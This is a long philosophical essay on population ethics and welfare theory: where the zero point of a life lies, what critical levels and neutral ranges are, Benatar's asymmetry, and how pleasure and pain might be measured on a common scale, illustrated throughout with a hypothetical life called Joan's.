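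Economists and philosophers who need a zero point have often set it at a life without experiences. Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, defined zero as the welfare of someone who spends their whole life in a coma, without any experiences. Blackorby and colleagues likewise count a life as neutral if it is as good as a life without experiences. Broome chose his zero for convenience and did not claim that a lifelong coma is neutral for the person. He noted that the level below which a life stops being good need not be his zero.

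A hedonist might think that any life without pleasure is bad, even if it is also free of pain. Brown replies that someone who calls such a life bad must think that something in it is bad, perhaps the missing pleasure, in which case the life isn't really empty. But then missing pleasures have to count as bads, and we need to know how much pleasure is missing. As in the example of Ash's chocolate, this could easily make everyone's life hugely negative.

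Theories of welfare also disagree about which lives are empty. A lifelong coma is empty if only pleasure and pain matter. If health is a good and illness a bad, the same life contains seventy years of illness, so it isn't empty. And if whether something is good depends on the rest of the life, as with solitude, there may be no way to say what an empty life would be. This definition works well for hedonists, at least, and Brown himself says it might be fine for anyone who is happy to think of a life as a collection of goods and bads.

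### Comparing a life with shorter versions of itself

Brown then looks for a definition that doesn't depend on a list of goods and bads, by considering how the value of a life changes as it goes on. For any age Joan reached, we can ask how good her life would have been for her if it had been the same up to that age and had ended then. If we plot the answers against her age, the curve rises while her life is getting better and falls while it is getting worse.

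The curve shows what she has accumulated so far, not how well she is doing at that moment. Brown explains the difference with a race in which a hare starts fast and then tires, and a tortoise catches him at the finishing line. The hare runs more slowly in the second half, but the distance he has covered still grows. If someone is in constant pain that slowly fades but never stops, we might say that things are getting better for them, but every further year adds pain, so their curve falls all the way to the end.

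Brown's guiding idea is that a good life is better if it is longer, and a bad life is better if it is shorter. A life is therefore good if its curve only rises, bad if it only falls, and neutral if it is flat, since it then makes no difference when the life ends. This accommodates different views about comas. If you think a lifelong coma is bad for a person, you presumably also think a shorter one would have been less bad, so on your view the curve falls and the life is bad. If you think the length makes no difference, the life is neutral.

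Most lives have curves that go both up and down, so they need a rule too. One rule, which Brown attributes to Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, compares the end of the curve with its beginning. Joan's life has no shortest version, since we can always imagine one half as long, so the rule uses the limit that the value of her life approaches as we imagine it shorter and shorter. Let *v*(*t*) be the value her life would have had if it had ended at age *t*, and let *T* be the age at which she died. Her life was good if *v*(*T*) is greater than the limit of *v*(*t*) as *t* approaches zero, and bad if it is smaller.

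This rule stays close to the everyday meaning of "better than nothing". Someone who loses her legs in a car accident may still judge that the rest of her life is better than nothing, compared with a life that ended at the accident. If we move that end point back towards her birth, the rest of her life includes more and more of it, until we are asking whether her whole life is worth having.

One technical difficulty is that the limit may not exist. If the value of a life were 1 divided by its length, for example, the value would grow without bound as the life got shorter. Brown fixes this by requiring only that the final value be higher, by some definite margin, than the values of all sufficiently short versions.

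A more serious difficulty is that two lives might start from different values. Imagine one life that starts near 0 and rises steadily to 1, and another whose value is 2 however long it lasts. The first counts as good because it ends higher than it began, while the second counts only as neutral. But the second is better, so once again a good life is worse than one that isn't good.

Broome avoids this by defining a neutral level of momentary welfare, at which it is just as good for a person to go on living as not (*A Life Worth Living*, a chapter of his 2004 book *Weighing Lives*). According to the review of *Weighing Lives* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this level counts as zero, and a life spent entirely at it has zero lifetime welfare. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ethically Neutral*, Bykvist (2007) spells out the resulting definition, on which a life is good if it is better for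 the person than a constantly neutral life and bad if it is worse. Broome accepts this definition only tentatively and doesn't find it very useful. This surprises Bykvist, who thinks a broadly utilitarian philosopher should want to know which lives are good for people.

A constantly neutral life has a flat curve, but it need not be empty. Bykvist imagines someone always engaged in worthwhile activities whose good and bad sides cancel out, as when the pleasure of looking forward to success offsets the unpleasantness of a struggle. Broome suggests that a constantly neutral life may be as bad as a life in a coma and that it would be better if such a life never started. Bykvist answers that it can't be bad for the person, because then it would be better for them to die than to carry on, and the life wouldn't be neutral. Anything bad about it must concern the critical level, the lifetime welfare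 at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse.

This definition makes every good life better than every neutral one, but it assumes that flat lives exist and are all equally good. If some flat lives are better than others, we have to decide whether a good life must be better than the best of them or only better than the worst, and Brown sees no reason to choose either.

### Why no definition fits every theory

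Brown proves that definitions based on the curve can't avoid this kind of trouble. Suppose a definition uses only how good the various lives are, measured on an interval scale, and which lives are shorter versions of which. Then for some possible theory of welfare, it will fail to pick out exactly one zero.

To see why, imagine a theory on which every life is flat and there are lives at every integer. Raising every value by one leaves the pattern unchanged. Since an interval scale has no zero of its own, nothing distinguishes the lives at 3 from the lives at 4 or at −100. They must therefore all be good, all be neutral or all be bad. They can't all be neutral, because they differ in value. They can't all be good, because zero would have to lie below all of them and there is no lowest value. Nor can they all be bad, because zero would have to lie above all of them and there is no highest value.

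Real theories of welfare are rarely so strange, and Brown proposes to exclude the ones that cause the problem. His main restriction is that all lives must start from the same value, meaning that the differences in value between lives must shrink to nothing as the lives get shorter. This is plausible, because two lives of 80 seconds can't differ enormously in the way that two lives of 80 years can.

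The restriction isn't quite enough by itself. If a theory contained only lives that get better and better from a shared starting value, they would all be good, and zero could lie at that value or anywhere below it. It seems natural to choose the starting value, and Brown suggests relaxing the requirement of a single possible zero to allow this. Alternatively, we can require that at least one possible life is flat. With both restrictions, we always get the same verdict whether we compare the end of a life with its beginning or compare the whole life with a flat one.

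This excludes theories on which the value of a life is its average welfare, because a pleasant life has the same average however short we make it. It also excludes theories that give weight to features a life has however early it ends. For example, someone might strongly prefer not to have been conceived through a sexual assault, even if she never learns that she was. If this affects her welfare, it would affect it just as much in a shorter life. Brown thinks one could reasonably deny that the preference is about her own life, and so that it affects her welfare, but he isn't sure the same answer would work for every such feature.

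John Stuart Mill's remark that it is better to be a human being dissatisfied than a pig satisfied raises a similar problem. If Mill meant that every human life is better than every pig's life, his view doesn't fit the restriction. If both lives start from the same value, a human life that only gets worse must end up below the life of a pig that never gets worse. Brown doubts that Mill meant to include every human life. Mill thought that humans are capable of higher pleasures, but a human life might have so few of them that a happy pig's life would be better.

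Brown concludes that no definition he considers suits all theories of welfare. Someone whose theory fits none of them could look for another definition, treat "good life" as a basic notion that needs no definition, or do without a zero point. But the excluded theories are fairly unusual. If the goods and bads in a life build up over time from nothing, as they do for Bentham and for anyone who adds up fulfilled and frustrated desires, the zero point is the starting total. An empty life and a flat life both end with that total, and a life is good if it ends with a higher one.

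For Joan, the question becomes whether one more year of mild contentment, with nothing else changed, would make her life better. If it would not, her contented years are at zero and her total is −24. If it would, the result depends on how much better. Her 76 years had an average score of about 5.7 and a contented year scores 6, so a contented year has to add roughly a third of a point for her life to be net positive. People may well disagree about whether it adds that much, but they would at least be judging an ordinary year rather than non-existence.

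### Whether being alive is itself good

So far the zero point has depended on what a life contains. Woodard's definition allows that merely being alive may be good or bad for us, and the philosopher Thomas Nagel thought it is good. In a 1970 paper on death, he wrote that when we set aside everything that makes experience better or worse, what remains is "emphatically positive". If Nagel is right, an empty life lies above zero, and a life can be net positive even if it contains more bad than good.

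Lee, in *The Neutrality of Life*, argues against this. He splits the value of a life into two parts, the value of what it contains and the value of life itself, and assumes that a life is worth living if the sum is above zero. People who share Nagel's view disagree about how bad the contents may be. Some think that life itself can make up only for moderately bad contents, others that it makes almost any life worth living. Lee asks all of them to consider three lives. Paradise is an excellent life of normal length. Eternity is an empty life that never ends, with nothing in it but neutral experiences of grey. Swift Hell is an awful life that lasts one minute. His argument has three premises:

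1. Paradise is better than Eternity.
2. Swift Hell is not worth living.
3. If life itself is valuable, then at least one of the first two premises is false.

It follows that life itself is not valuable. Few people would deny either of the first two premises, so Lee spends nearly all his effort defending the third, by asking how the value of being alive depends on how long one lives.

On the simplest view, the value of being alive grows in proportion to the length of the life. Eternity then has infinite value, because it goes on forever and contains nothing bad, while the value of Paradise is finite. The same problem arises when both lives are finite. Suppose that being alive is worth 1 unit a year and that the contents of Paradise are worth another 100 units a year. Over 73 years, the world life expectancy that Lee uses, Paradise is worth 7,373 units, so an empty life of 7,374 years would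 be better.

One could object that adding up welfare over time has this kind of result anyway, as the hedonists' long-lived oyster showed. Lee answers that the oyster is a real puzzle because nearly everyone agrees that pleasure is good. But people dispute whether life itself is good, so we can avoid the bad result here by denying that it is. That seems fair, but it means that the case of Eternity will do little to persuade someone who has already accepted the conclusion about the oyster.

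To avoid the problem, we could say that being alive is worth a fixed amount, *b*, however long one lives. This view is meant to make some bad lives of ordinary length worth living, so *b* has to be large enough to offset decades of net suffering. Lee defines Swift Hell as a life that squeezes almost all of that suffering into one minute. There are 38,368,800 minutes in 73 years, so the suffering would be nearly that many times as intense as in the original life. The contents of Swift Hell are worth slightly more than −*b*, and being alive adds *b*, so the total is just above zero. The view therefore implies that one minute of unimaginable agony, with nothing before or after it, would be a life worth living.

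The remaining option is a compromise in which the value of being alive grows with the length of the life but levels off. Lee uses the formula *ct*/(*t* + *n*), where *t* is the life's length in years, *c* is the most that being alive can be worth, and *n* is the number of years it takes to reach half of *c*. Being alive for a minute is then worth almost nothing, and being alive forever is worth only *c*, so neither of the earlier problems arises in its original form.

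To show that they come back, Lee replaces two of the lives. He starts with Bad Life, which lasts 73 years and is as bad as a life of that length can be while still worth living. Good Life also lasts 73 years, and its contents are good to the same degree that Bad Life's are bad. Short Hell lasts one year and, like Bad Life, is only just worth living. The table shows the results of his formula for three values of *n*, taking the value of being alive for 73 years as one unit.

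| Years to reach half the maximum (*n*) | Value of Eternity | Value of Good Life | How bad a year in Short Hell is, compared with an average year in Bad Life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 | 1.1 | just under 2 | nearly 10 times as bad |
| 73 | 2 | just under 2 | nearly twice as bad |
| 730 | 11 | just under 2 | slightly worse |

When *n* is large, Eternity is far better than Good Life. When *n* is small, a very short life can be worth living even if it is much worse, year for year, than the worst long life that is worth living. Lee focuses on the middle row, where he thinks both bad results occur at once. Another problem is that a life of 100,000 years whose average year was slightly better than in Bad Life would not be worth living, because the suffering would keep growing while the value of being alive had nearly stopped growing.

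The worse Bad Life is, the harder these results are to accept. If Nagel is right that even plentiful bads can leave a life worth living, Good Life is very good and Short Hell is dreadful, and Lee's results are hard to accept. But suppose someone claims only that life itself can make up for slightly bad contents. Then Good Life is only slightly good, and Short Hell, in the middle row, is one mildly unpleasant year. Calling such a year just worth living is much less shocking. Lee says the view loses most of its interest if the value of life itself is very small. Perhaps it does, but a small value could still decide a close case like Joan's.

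Lee considers other ways to resist the argument. The value of life might depend on the variety of experience it contains instead of its length, since Eternity and Swift Hell are both monotonous. But then a life of pain, hunger, nausea, frustration and itching, each of them mild, could be worth living because of its variety. Or being alive might be worth more the more goods a life contains. That gives the right answer about all of these lives, but Lee asks why we should then credit life itself and not the goods. It would be like saying that belief is valuable, but only when it amounts to knowledge.

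Or perhaps life itself is good, but any ordinary good or bad, however small, outweighs it. Eternity is then worse than any life with something good in it, and Swift Hell is not worth living. But a single pinprick would also outweigh the whole value of being alive, so no life with more bad than good could be worth living, which would defeat the purpose of Nagel's view. The same problem arises if the value of life itself can't be compared with the value of its contents. Lee also considers theories that use average welfare, or a mixture of average and total, but rejects them because of other implications, such as that a superb one-minute life would be better than Paradise.

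Lee dismisses without argument the opposite view, that being alive is bad in itself. Brown describes a theory like this, on which every year of life contains a fixed amount of badness that its pleasures have to outweigh. An empty life is then bad, so a life has to be better than empty to reach zero. Suppose the fixed badness is 2 units a year. Forty years with 1 unit of pleasure each come to −40, while five years with 5 units of pain each come to −35. The theory therefore implies that it would be better for someone to have five more years of pain than forty more years of mild pleasure. This is a strong reason to reject the theory, and Lee could have given it.

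For Joan, the simplest version of Nagel's view has the same effect as moving the zero from 6 to 5. With zero at a score of 6, her total was −24. If each of her 76 years is worth one extra unit just because she was alive, the total rises to +52, the same as with zero at 5. Lee suggests that when people imagine a life with more bad than good in it and feel that it is still worth living, that life may not really contain more bad than good. Someone who thinks Joan's life was worth living despite a total of −24 may be right about Joan but have put the zero in the wrong place.

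## Lives worth starting, worth continuing and worth adding to a population

"Worth living" has several meanings, so two people can agree about every pleasure and pain in Joan's life, and about where zero lies, and still disagree about whether her life was worth living. The phrase can mean that her life was good for her, that at some age she had reason to go on with it, or that the world was better for having her in it. Each meaning has its own threshold, and a life can be above one and below another.

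### Going on, being good for someone, and adding to the world

In *A Life Worth Living*, Broome defines the neutral level for extending a life as the momentary welfare at which living on and not living on are equally good for the person. Whether someone has reason to continue therefore depends only on the years ahead, whereas their whole life counts towards whether it is net positive.

With the zero point set at a score of 5, Joan's whole life came to +52. Suppose her illness began at 51, after all her great joys. The rest of her life then consisted of eight years of illness at −3 each and 17 years of contentment at +1 each, a total of −7. On these numbers, a life that ended at 51 would have been slightly better for her, though her life was clearly net positive either way. Four years later, halfway through the illness, the rest of her life was worth +5, though she could not have known either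 figure at the time.

On Broome's theory, each person adds their lifetime welfare minus the critical level to the value of the world. If the critical level were 60, Joan's existence would make the world worse by 8, leaving aside her effects on other people, even though her life was good for her. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that "a life barely worth living" can therefore mean either a life at a level only just worth continuing or a life only just worth adding to the population.

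Many people would not expect there to be a single critical level. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, describes the common intuition that adding a person to the world is usually neither good nor bad in itself. For example, economists who value road safety improvements count the people saved but not the children and grandchildren those people go on to have. Most of us think it is bad to add a life full of suffering, and some think it is good to add a superb one, but the intuition covers a wide range of lives in between.

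Broome shows that "neither good nor bad" can't mean "equally good" across such a range. Suppose we could add a fifth person to a world of four, and that person's life would be either very good or mediocre, with both levels inside the range. If adding either life left the world exactly as good as before, the two larger worlds would be equally good. But they contain the same five people, and one is better for the fifth person and no worse for anyone else. So there can be at most one level at which adding a person leaves the world equally good. In *The Neutral Level for Existence* (2004), the assumptions of Broome's wider theory imply that there is exactly one such level, though he thinks its exact location is vague.

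### Why Broome sets the critical level above zero

A critical level of zero leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely above zero would be better than a smaller one in which everyone's life is superb. Bykvist notes that Broome can't rely much on this as a reason to raise the critical level, because Broome distrusts our intuitions about very large numbers. Bykvist finds two other arguments for raising it in Broome's work.

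One suggestion is that it would be better if a constantly neutral life never started. Since such a life can't be bad for the person, it would have to be bad for the world, perhaps because it is meaningless, as Broome elsewhere says of a lifelong coma. But in Broome's theory, only people's welfare and its distribution can affect the value of the world. If meaninglessness lowers the person's welfare, the life isn't neutral. If it doesn't, it could matter only by changing the pattern of welfare over the life. It can't do that, because a coma and a life of worthwhile struggles whose pleasures and pains cancel out both have zero welfare throughout.

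Broome's other argument appeals to the value of long lives. A couple can either prolong the life of the child they have or have a new baby instead. Most people find it obvious that they should save the child, even if the total welfare would be the same. Suppose there are four periods of life to hand out, each worth 1 unit, and call the critical level *v*. One person who lives for all four periods contributes 4 − *v*. Two people who live for two periods each contribute 4 − 2*v* together. The single long life is better only if *v* is above zero.

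Bykvist thinks we react to the couple as we do mostly because the child already exists and would lose something, and because parents have special duties to the children they have. Broome's formula, by contrast, favours the long life just as much when nobody involved exists yet. It also gives the wrong answer if the new baby's life would be good enough, since most people would not let a child die to make room for a baby with a blissful future. To avoid this, Broome would have to set the critical level close to bliss.

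That would make another problem much worse. With a critical level of 60, adding one wretched life at −40 lowers the value of the world by 100. Adding thirteen lives like Joan's, at +52, lowers it by 8 each, or 104 altogether, so adding the wretched person would be better than adding the thirteen. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called this kind of result the sadistic conclusion. Bykvist advises Broome to set the critical level at zero and accept the repugnant conclusion as the lesser evil. Bykvist's objections to Broome's two arguments seem right, though people who find the repugnant conclusion intolerable will want a different solution. A high critical level would not be a reason to think Joan's life is any worse for her.

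### Benatar on starting and continuing

The philosopher David Benatar thinks a life can be worth continuing even if it was not worth starting. In a passage quoted in Bayne's *In Defence of Genethical Parity* (2010), he observes that most people don't think a missing limb makes a life bad enough to end, but that most of them think it better not to create someone who will lack a limb. He says that ending a life needs a stronger justification than not starting one.

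Bayne doubts that this shows there are two standards. We may be confusing the thought that a life is not worth starting with the thought that the parents should have had a different, better-off child if they could. The intuition also weakens if we imagine a world where everybody lacks a limb. A higher standard for starting lives is also hard to define. If it requires that a child have a normal chance of a good life, it rises as average welfare rises, and it may rule out a large share of the children now alive. Bayne prefers a single standard, on which a life is worth starting or continuing if its goods outweigh its harms. As Joan's case shows, this standard can still give different answers about starting and continuing the same life, because the first depends on the whole life and the second on the years ahead.

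Benatar's own standard for starting a life is so high that no actual life meets it. The argument for it, which Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, restates and defends, has four premises:

1. It is bad when there is pain.
2. It is good when there is pleasure.
3. It is good when there is no pain, even if nobody exists to benefit.
4. When there is no pleasure, that is not bad unless somebody misses out.

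If Joan had never existed, the pain of her illness would have been absent, which by premise 3 is an advantage over the actual world. Her joys would have been absent too, but nobody would have missed them, so by premise 4 their presence gives the actual world no advantage. Never existing is therefore better for her, however great her joys were. The same reasoning applies to any life that contains some pain.

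Hardly anyone disputes the first two premises. Benatar defends the other two by arguing that they best explain four common judgements:

- We have a duty not to create miserable people, but no duty to create happy ones.
- It is odd to have a child for that child's own benefit, but not odd to refrain because the child would suffer.
- Parents can regret, for a child's sake, having created a child who suffers, but nobody can regret for a child's sake that a happy child was never born.
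- We feel sad for people who suffer far away, but not about the happy people missing from an uninhabited island.

David Spurrett objects that many people believe in a duty to have children, because God commands it or the nation needs them. Benatar answers that these duties don't exist for the child's sake, which seems a good answer. Rivka Weinberg explains the judgements more simply by arguing that only people who exist at some time have interests, so nobody's interests suffer if we fail to create a happy person. Benatar replies that this considers only cases where we break the supposed duties. When we keep them, creating a happy person benefits someone who exists, while not creating a miserable person benefits nobody who exists. Weinberg could answer that we have a duty only if breaking it would wrong someone.

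Thaddeus Metz argues that even if all four of Benatar's premises are true, we need to know how much good and bad a life contains before we call it a harm. Smuts (2013), in *To Be or Never to Have Been*, likewise holds that a life with much good and little bad is a net benefit. Benatar replies that the amounts are irrelevant, because the presence of pleasure is no advantage over its absence when that absence deprives nobody.

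This answer depends on what Benatar means by "good" and "not bad". He explains that he is making comparisons, so that the absence of Joan's pain is better than its presence, judged by the interests she has in the case where she exists. But judged by those same interests, the presence of her joys is surely better than their absence, which Benatar's version of premise 4 denies. It is hard to see why her interests should settle the comparison for her pains but not for her joys. His four common judgements don't remove the difficulty, because they mostly concern what we should do or regret.

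Even if the asymmetry were sound, it would not make Joan's life net negative. Under premise 2, pleasures are good for people who exist, so Benatar could accept her total of +52 and still think that never existing would have been better for her.

Benatar also thinks that people who already exist usually have reason to go on living, because death deprives them of future goods and annihilates them. Several critics deny that he can consistently hold this view. McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett, in *Better No Longer to Be*, argue that his premises, together with his view of how bad life is, count against continuing to live as well as against being born. Leak (2026), in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, reaches the same conclusion while granting that deprivation and annihilation can make death bad.

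Leak mainly targets a separate argument of Benatar's, that almost all lives go very badly and that people overrate their own. If the years ahead contain more bad than good, death doesn't deprive the person of anything on balance. Benatar allows that a cheerful outlook can itself improve a life. In Leak's example, it adds 30 units to a future otherwise worth −20, which makes it worthwhile to go on living. But Leak thinks that if Benatar is right about how badly lives go, cheerfulness would make few of them, if any, positive. Benatar compares annihilation to destroying a great painting that has decayed beyond repair, which is regrettable even when it is for the best. Leak replies that regret doesn't change which outcome is better.

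Leak's argument is persuasive against Benatar's two arguments taken together, but not against the distinction between starting and continuing a life. When Joan's illness ended, she had 17 contented years ahead of her, worth +17, and those years were worth having whether or not her life was worth starting. The problem Leak raises comes from Benatar's bleak estimate of how lives go, so people who don't share that estimate can keep the distinction.

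### Would you end it, repeat it, or undo it?

People who wonder about their own lives tend to ask whether they would want to end their life, live it again, or never have been born. They rarely add up units of welfare. Smuts (2013), in *Five Tests for What Makes a Life Worth Living*, examines such questions as tests. His idea of a life worth living covers more than welfare. For him, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades may make his life more worth living but not better for himself, and a supremely happy Hitler would not have had a life worth living. Still, most of the faults Smuts finds in these tests would also mislead someone asking only whether a life was net positive.

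The simplest test is that a life is worth living if the person doesn't want to end it. But people can be wrong about this. A teenager in despair because a two-week relationship has ended may have a very good life ahead, and people whose lives are bad may go on because they are afraid of death. In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, the character Philo uses this fear to explain why so few people kill themselves if life is as miserable as he believes. He says we are "terrified, not bribed" into carrying on. Even if Philo is too pessimistic, the fear of death makes wanting to live poor evidence that a life is good.

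Smuts tries to repair the test by asking what a well-informed person *should* do, but the answer can depend on other people's interests. A parent may have a duty to stay alive for their children, however bad the parent's own life is. A person with a very good life may have reason to give it up to save many others. Smuts adds exceptions for such cases until the test has almost no content.

The exceptions don't solve the problem of timing. Suppose someone's welfare so far totals −30, and they expect the rest of their life to add +10. If they are right, they have good reason to go on, but their life as a whole will still be net negative, at −20. If they are wrong, they may want to go on even though neither the years ahead nor the whole life will be good. So neither wanting to continue nor having good reason to continue shows that a life is net positive.

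Asking whether you would live the same life again does cover your whole life. Friedrich Nietzsche imagined a demon who tells you that your life will return forever, identical in every detail. But Smuts thinks that a repeated life would be worth less than the original, just as a poet with amnesia who writes the same great poem for the hundredth time achieves less than the first time. A life that is only just worth living might therefore not be worth repeating. If you remembered the first life, you would also feel something like lifelong déjà vu, so the second life wouldn't be the same. Smuts sees no reason why you should care about a repeat you wouldn't recognize as one.

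Someone may also refuse to live another life simply because they have had enough. Cicero has the aged Cato say that he would protest if a god offered to put him back in the cradle. Philo takes this as evidence that even the best lives are bad. But Cato was looking forward to an afterlife, and in any case a person can decline another life without wishing they had never lived this one.

Smuts finds the wish never to have been born a more useful test. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that people who resent their existence must think their lives are not worth living. Their resentment covers the past as well as the future, and it doesn't depend on how they feel about dying or repeating their lives. But the wish can be mistaken. The heartbroken teenager may sincerely wish never to have been born, and the philosopher Saul Smilansky points out that someone might wish it out of self-loathing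 despite an otherwise happy life.

Smuts therefore leaves out the person's own attitude and asks whether a benevolent caretaker who knew all the facts in advance would let the life begin. This avoids most of the mistakes, but the caretaker, like Joan's guardian angel, must already know what makes a life worth living in order to decide. Smuts therefore recommends the test only as an aid until we have a theory. He also allows that the caretaker might find that the reasons favor neither choice, and calls such lives "worth neither".

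### A range instead of a point

Rabinowicz defines this middle category more exactly as the "personal neutral range", the range of lives that are neither better nor worse for the person than never existing. On his account, one thing is better than another if we ought to prefer it. If it is permissible to prefer either, neither is better, but they are not equally good. Someone who cared only about Joan could then reasonably prefer that she live a life in this range or that she never exist.

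The same range could then serve as the critical level. Adding a life would improve the world only if the life was good for the person, and worsen it only if the life was bad for them, which avoids the sadistic conclusion. The repugnant conclusion would also become easier to accept, because a life just above the range is much better than one just below it.

Broome objects that lives in such a range are "greedy", meaning that adding them can stop harm to other people from making the outcome worse. In Rabinowicz's version of the example, Adam has a welfare of 3 and Eve has 4. We lower Eve to 3 and add Cain at 3, which is inside the range. One change is bad and the other is neutral, so the result should be worse, but on the range view it is neither better nor worse. Rabinowicz answers that "neutral" here doesn't mean "makes no difference". Adding Cain doesn't leave the world equally good, so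 there is no reason to expect Eve's loss to make the result worse overall. This answer is consistent, but on the range view, adding enough people like Cain can stop even an enormous loss to Adam and Eve from making the outcome worse, which is much harder to accept.

Thornley raises a different problem in *Neutral-Set Views and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*. If all lives lie on one scale and a range of that scale is neutral, the range must include a life consisting only of dreamless sleep and a moment of happiness, or one consisting only of dreamless sleep and a moment of suffering. It seems wrong to call either life neutral.

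Thornley thinks the imprecision lies instead in the exchange rate between goods and bads. Even if a child knows exactly how Brussels sprouts and jelly taste, eating five sprouts to get some jelly may be neither worth it nor not worth it. If the two options were exactly equal, taking away one sprout would make the trade worth it, but it may well not. The comparison between a turbulent life and a drab one can be imprecise in the same way.

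In the simplest version, a life has an amount of happiness *h* and an amount of suffering *s*, and its value is *wh* − (1 − *w*)*s*, where *w* is the weight of happiness. Thornley supposes, for illustration, that every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is acceptable. Offsetting one unit of suffering then takes between two-thirds of a unit and one and a half units of happiness, depending on the weight. A life is good if it is better than an empty life on at least one acceptable weight and worse on none.

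| Life (happiness, suffering) | Value if *w* = 0.4 | Value if *w* = 0.5 | Value if *w* = 0.6 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Exactly neutral |
| (9, 9) | −1.8 | 0 | +1.8 | Neither good, bad nor exactly neutral |
| (10, 9) | −1.4 | +0.5 | +2.4 | Neither good, bad nor exactly neutral |

The life (9, 9) can't be exactly neutral. If it were, an extra unit of happiness would make it good, and the last row shows that it doesn't. An empty life is exactly neutral, so any pleasure, however small, makes it good, and any pain makes it bad. The undecided range widens as a life contains more happiness and suffering. With 6 units of suffering, a life is bad if it has 4 units of happiness or fewer, good if it has 9 or more, and undecided in between.

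Oddly, on this view the life (1, 0) is good and (8, 7) is undecided, yet neither is better than the other. Thornley accepts this because a small improvement to either would not settle which to prefer. It also seems arbitrary for the undecided range to end at exactly 9 units rather than 8.9, though one could reply that its edges are vague, as Rabinowicz says of his own range.

Joan's life has 76 units above a zero of 5 and 24 below it. Her life is net positive on all of Thornley's illustrative weights, since even at one and a half units of happiness for each unit of suffering, her total is +40. But if the acceptable rates ranged from two units to four, her total would range from +28 to −20. Her life would then be neither net positive nor net negative, even if she had spent one more summer in Norway.

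## Measuring pleasure and pain on a common scale

An exchange rate of two units of pleasure for one unit of pain means nothing until we know what a unit of each is. The units also have to measure how much pleasure or pain there is, rather than how good or bad it is for the person. In Woodard's example, Smith is at −10 or −1 in one pair of outcomes, and at +1 or +10 in another. If the numbers stand for his welfare, the two gaps matter equally to him by definition, because each is 9 units. We can ask whether the gap in pain matters more to him only if the numbers stand for amounts of pleasure and pain. So we need a way to tell when a pleasure and a pain are equally large before we decide how much either counts, and it isn't obvious that there is one.

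### Bentham, Sidgwick and Edgeworth

On Bentham's measure, the amount of a pleasure is its intensity multiplied by its duration, or the area under the curve of intensity over time if the intensity varies. An anonymous reviewer complained in 1871 that saying the pleasure of a beefsteak is to that of a glass of beer as five to four conveys nothing. Skyrms and Narens (2019), in *Measuring the hedonimeter*, quote this complaint along with tests of equality that Bentham proposed. By these tests, two pains are equal if a person would as soon escape one as the other, and a pleasure and a pain are equal if the person would as soon have both as neither.

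Skyrms and Narens explain how comparisons like these could yield numbers. Suppose Joan is indifferent between an hour of steady contentment and 40 minutes of delight plus 20 minutes of boredom. Contentment then lies two-thirds of the way from boredom to delight, and enough comparisons of this kind would put all her feelings on an interval scale. To find the zero point, she compares episodes of different lengths. An episode that lasts no time contains no pleasure or pain, so a feeling has zero intensity if an hour of it is worth as much to her as no time at all. That gives a ratio scale, on which only the size of the unit is arbitrary.

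This assumes that Joan can compare any two episodes, which Skyrms and Narens admit is psychologically questionable. It also assumes that the order of her feelings doesn't matter. Hating to eat dessert before soup is consistent with this, because changing the order of the courses changes how much pleasure each one gives.

A bigger problem is that the method relies on preferences. If Joan won't accept an hour of pain for the sake of an hour of pleasure, Bentham's test implies that the pleasure is smaller than the pain. The test can't show that the two are equal in size but the pain counts for more, because it already assumes that equal amounts of pleasure and pain count equally.

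Henry Sidgwick, in a passage that Woodard quotes, thought that arranging pleasures on a scale leads us to assume a "hedonistic zero, or perfectly neutral feeling". Bain and Brady (2014), in *Pain, Pleasure, and Unpleasure*, ask whether any experiences are neutral, or whether pleasure shades directly into its opposite. A speaker in a dialogue in Tomasik's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* (2015) worries that the zero might be arbitrary, using the example of a simple learning program whose rewards run from 0 to 1. If the neutral point is 0.5, a reward of 0.7 offsets one of 0.3, but if it is 1, nearly everything that happens to the program is suffering.

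Skyrms and Narens's method suggests the reply that the zero stops being arbitrary once the program can choose how long to go on. To get the highest total, the program should quit rather than continue at 0.3 if zero lies at 0.5, but should continue if zero lies at 0. People can also make this kind of comparison by asking whether another hour of a feeling would be worth having for its own sake. We can therefore look for Sidgwick's zero, though we again find it by consulting preferences.

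In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a unit of pleasure that doesn't depend on preferences. His unit was the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, and he treated all such increases as equal. A passage reproduced in *hedonimetry* describes his imaginary "psychophysical machine", which would continuously record the intensity of someone's pleasure. He thought its needle would spend whole hours near zero and sometimes spring up "towards infinity".

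Edgeworth's method has a difficulty in that it assumes all noticeable steps are the same size. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, suggest that we might notice a pain getting worse only when it grows by a constant percentage. If the percentage were 10, a pain twenty steps above a mild one would be about 7 times as intense as the mild one, and a pain forty steps above it would be about 45 times as intense, though Edgeworth's count would only double from the first pain to the second.

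Gómez-Emilsson and Percy use noticeable steps in a thought experiment. Someone starts in a neutral state, and an experimenter adds tiny amounts of pain, counting one step each time the person notices a change. The count ends when the person loses consciousness or no longer notices any increase. They argue that someone with many more steps would have a different experience from someone with few, so the range of human feeling doesn't just depend on how we mark the scale. That seems right, but the number of steps doesn't settle how intense the last one is, because a person could have more steps just by noticing smaller changes.

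### Matching a pleasure with a pain

Psychologists have tried to compare intensities more directly through cross-modality matching, a method S. S. Stevens developed. People adjust a stimulus to one sense until it seems as strong as a stimulus to another. For example, they might turn up a tone until its loudness seems as strong as a drink's sweetness. Woodard thinks this method might let us match a pleasure with a pain. You could set a tone to match the pleasantness of a warm bath, then find a degree of cold whose unpleasantness matches the same tone. If each lasts half an hour, and the amount is intensity times duration, the bath gives as much pleasure as the cold gives pain, and you can establish this without deciding whether the bath would be worth the cold.

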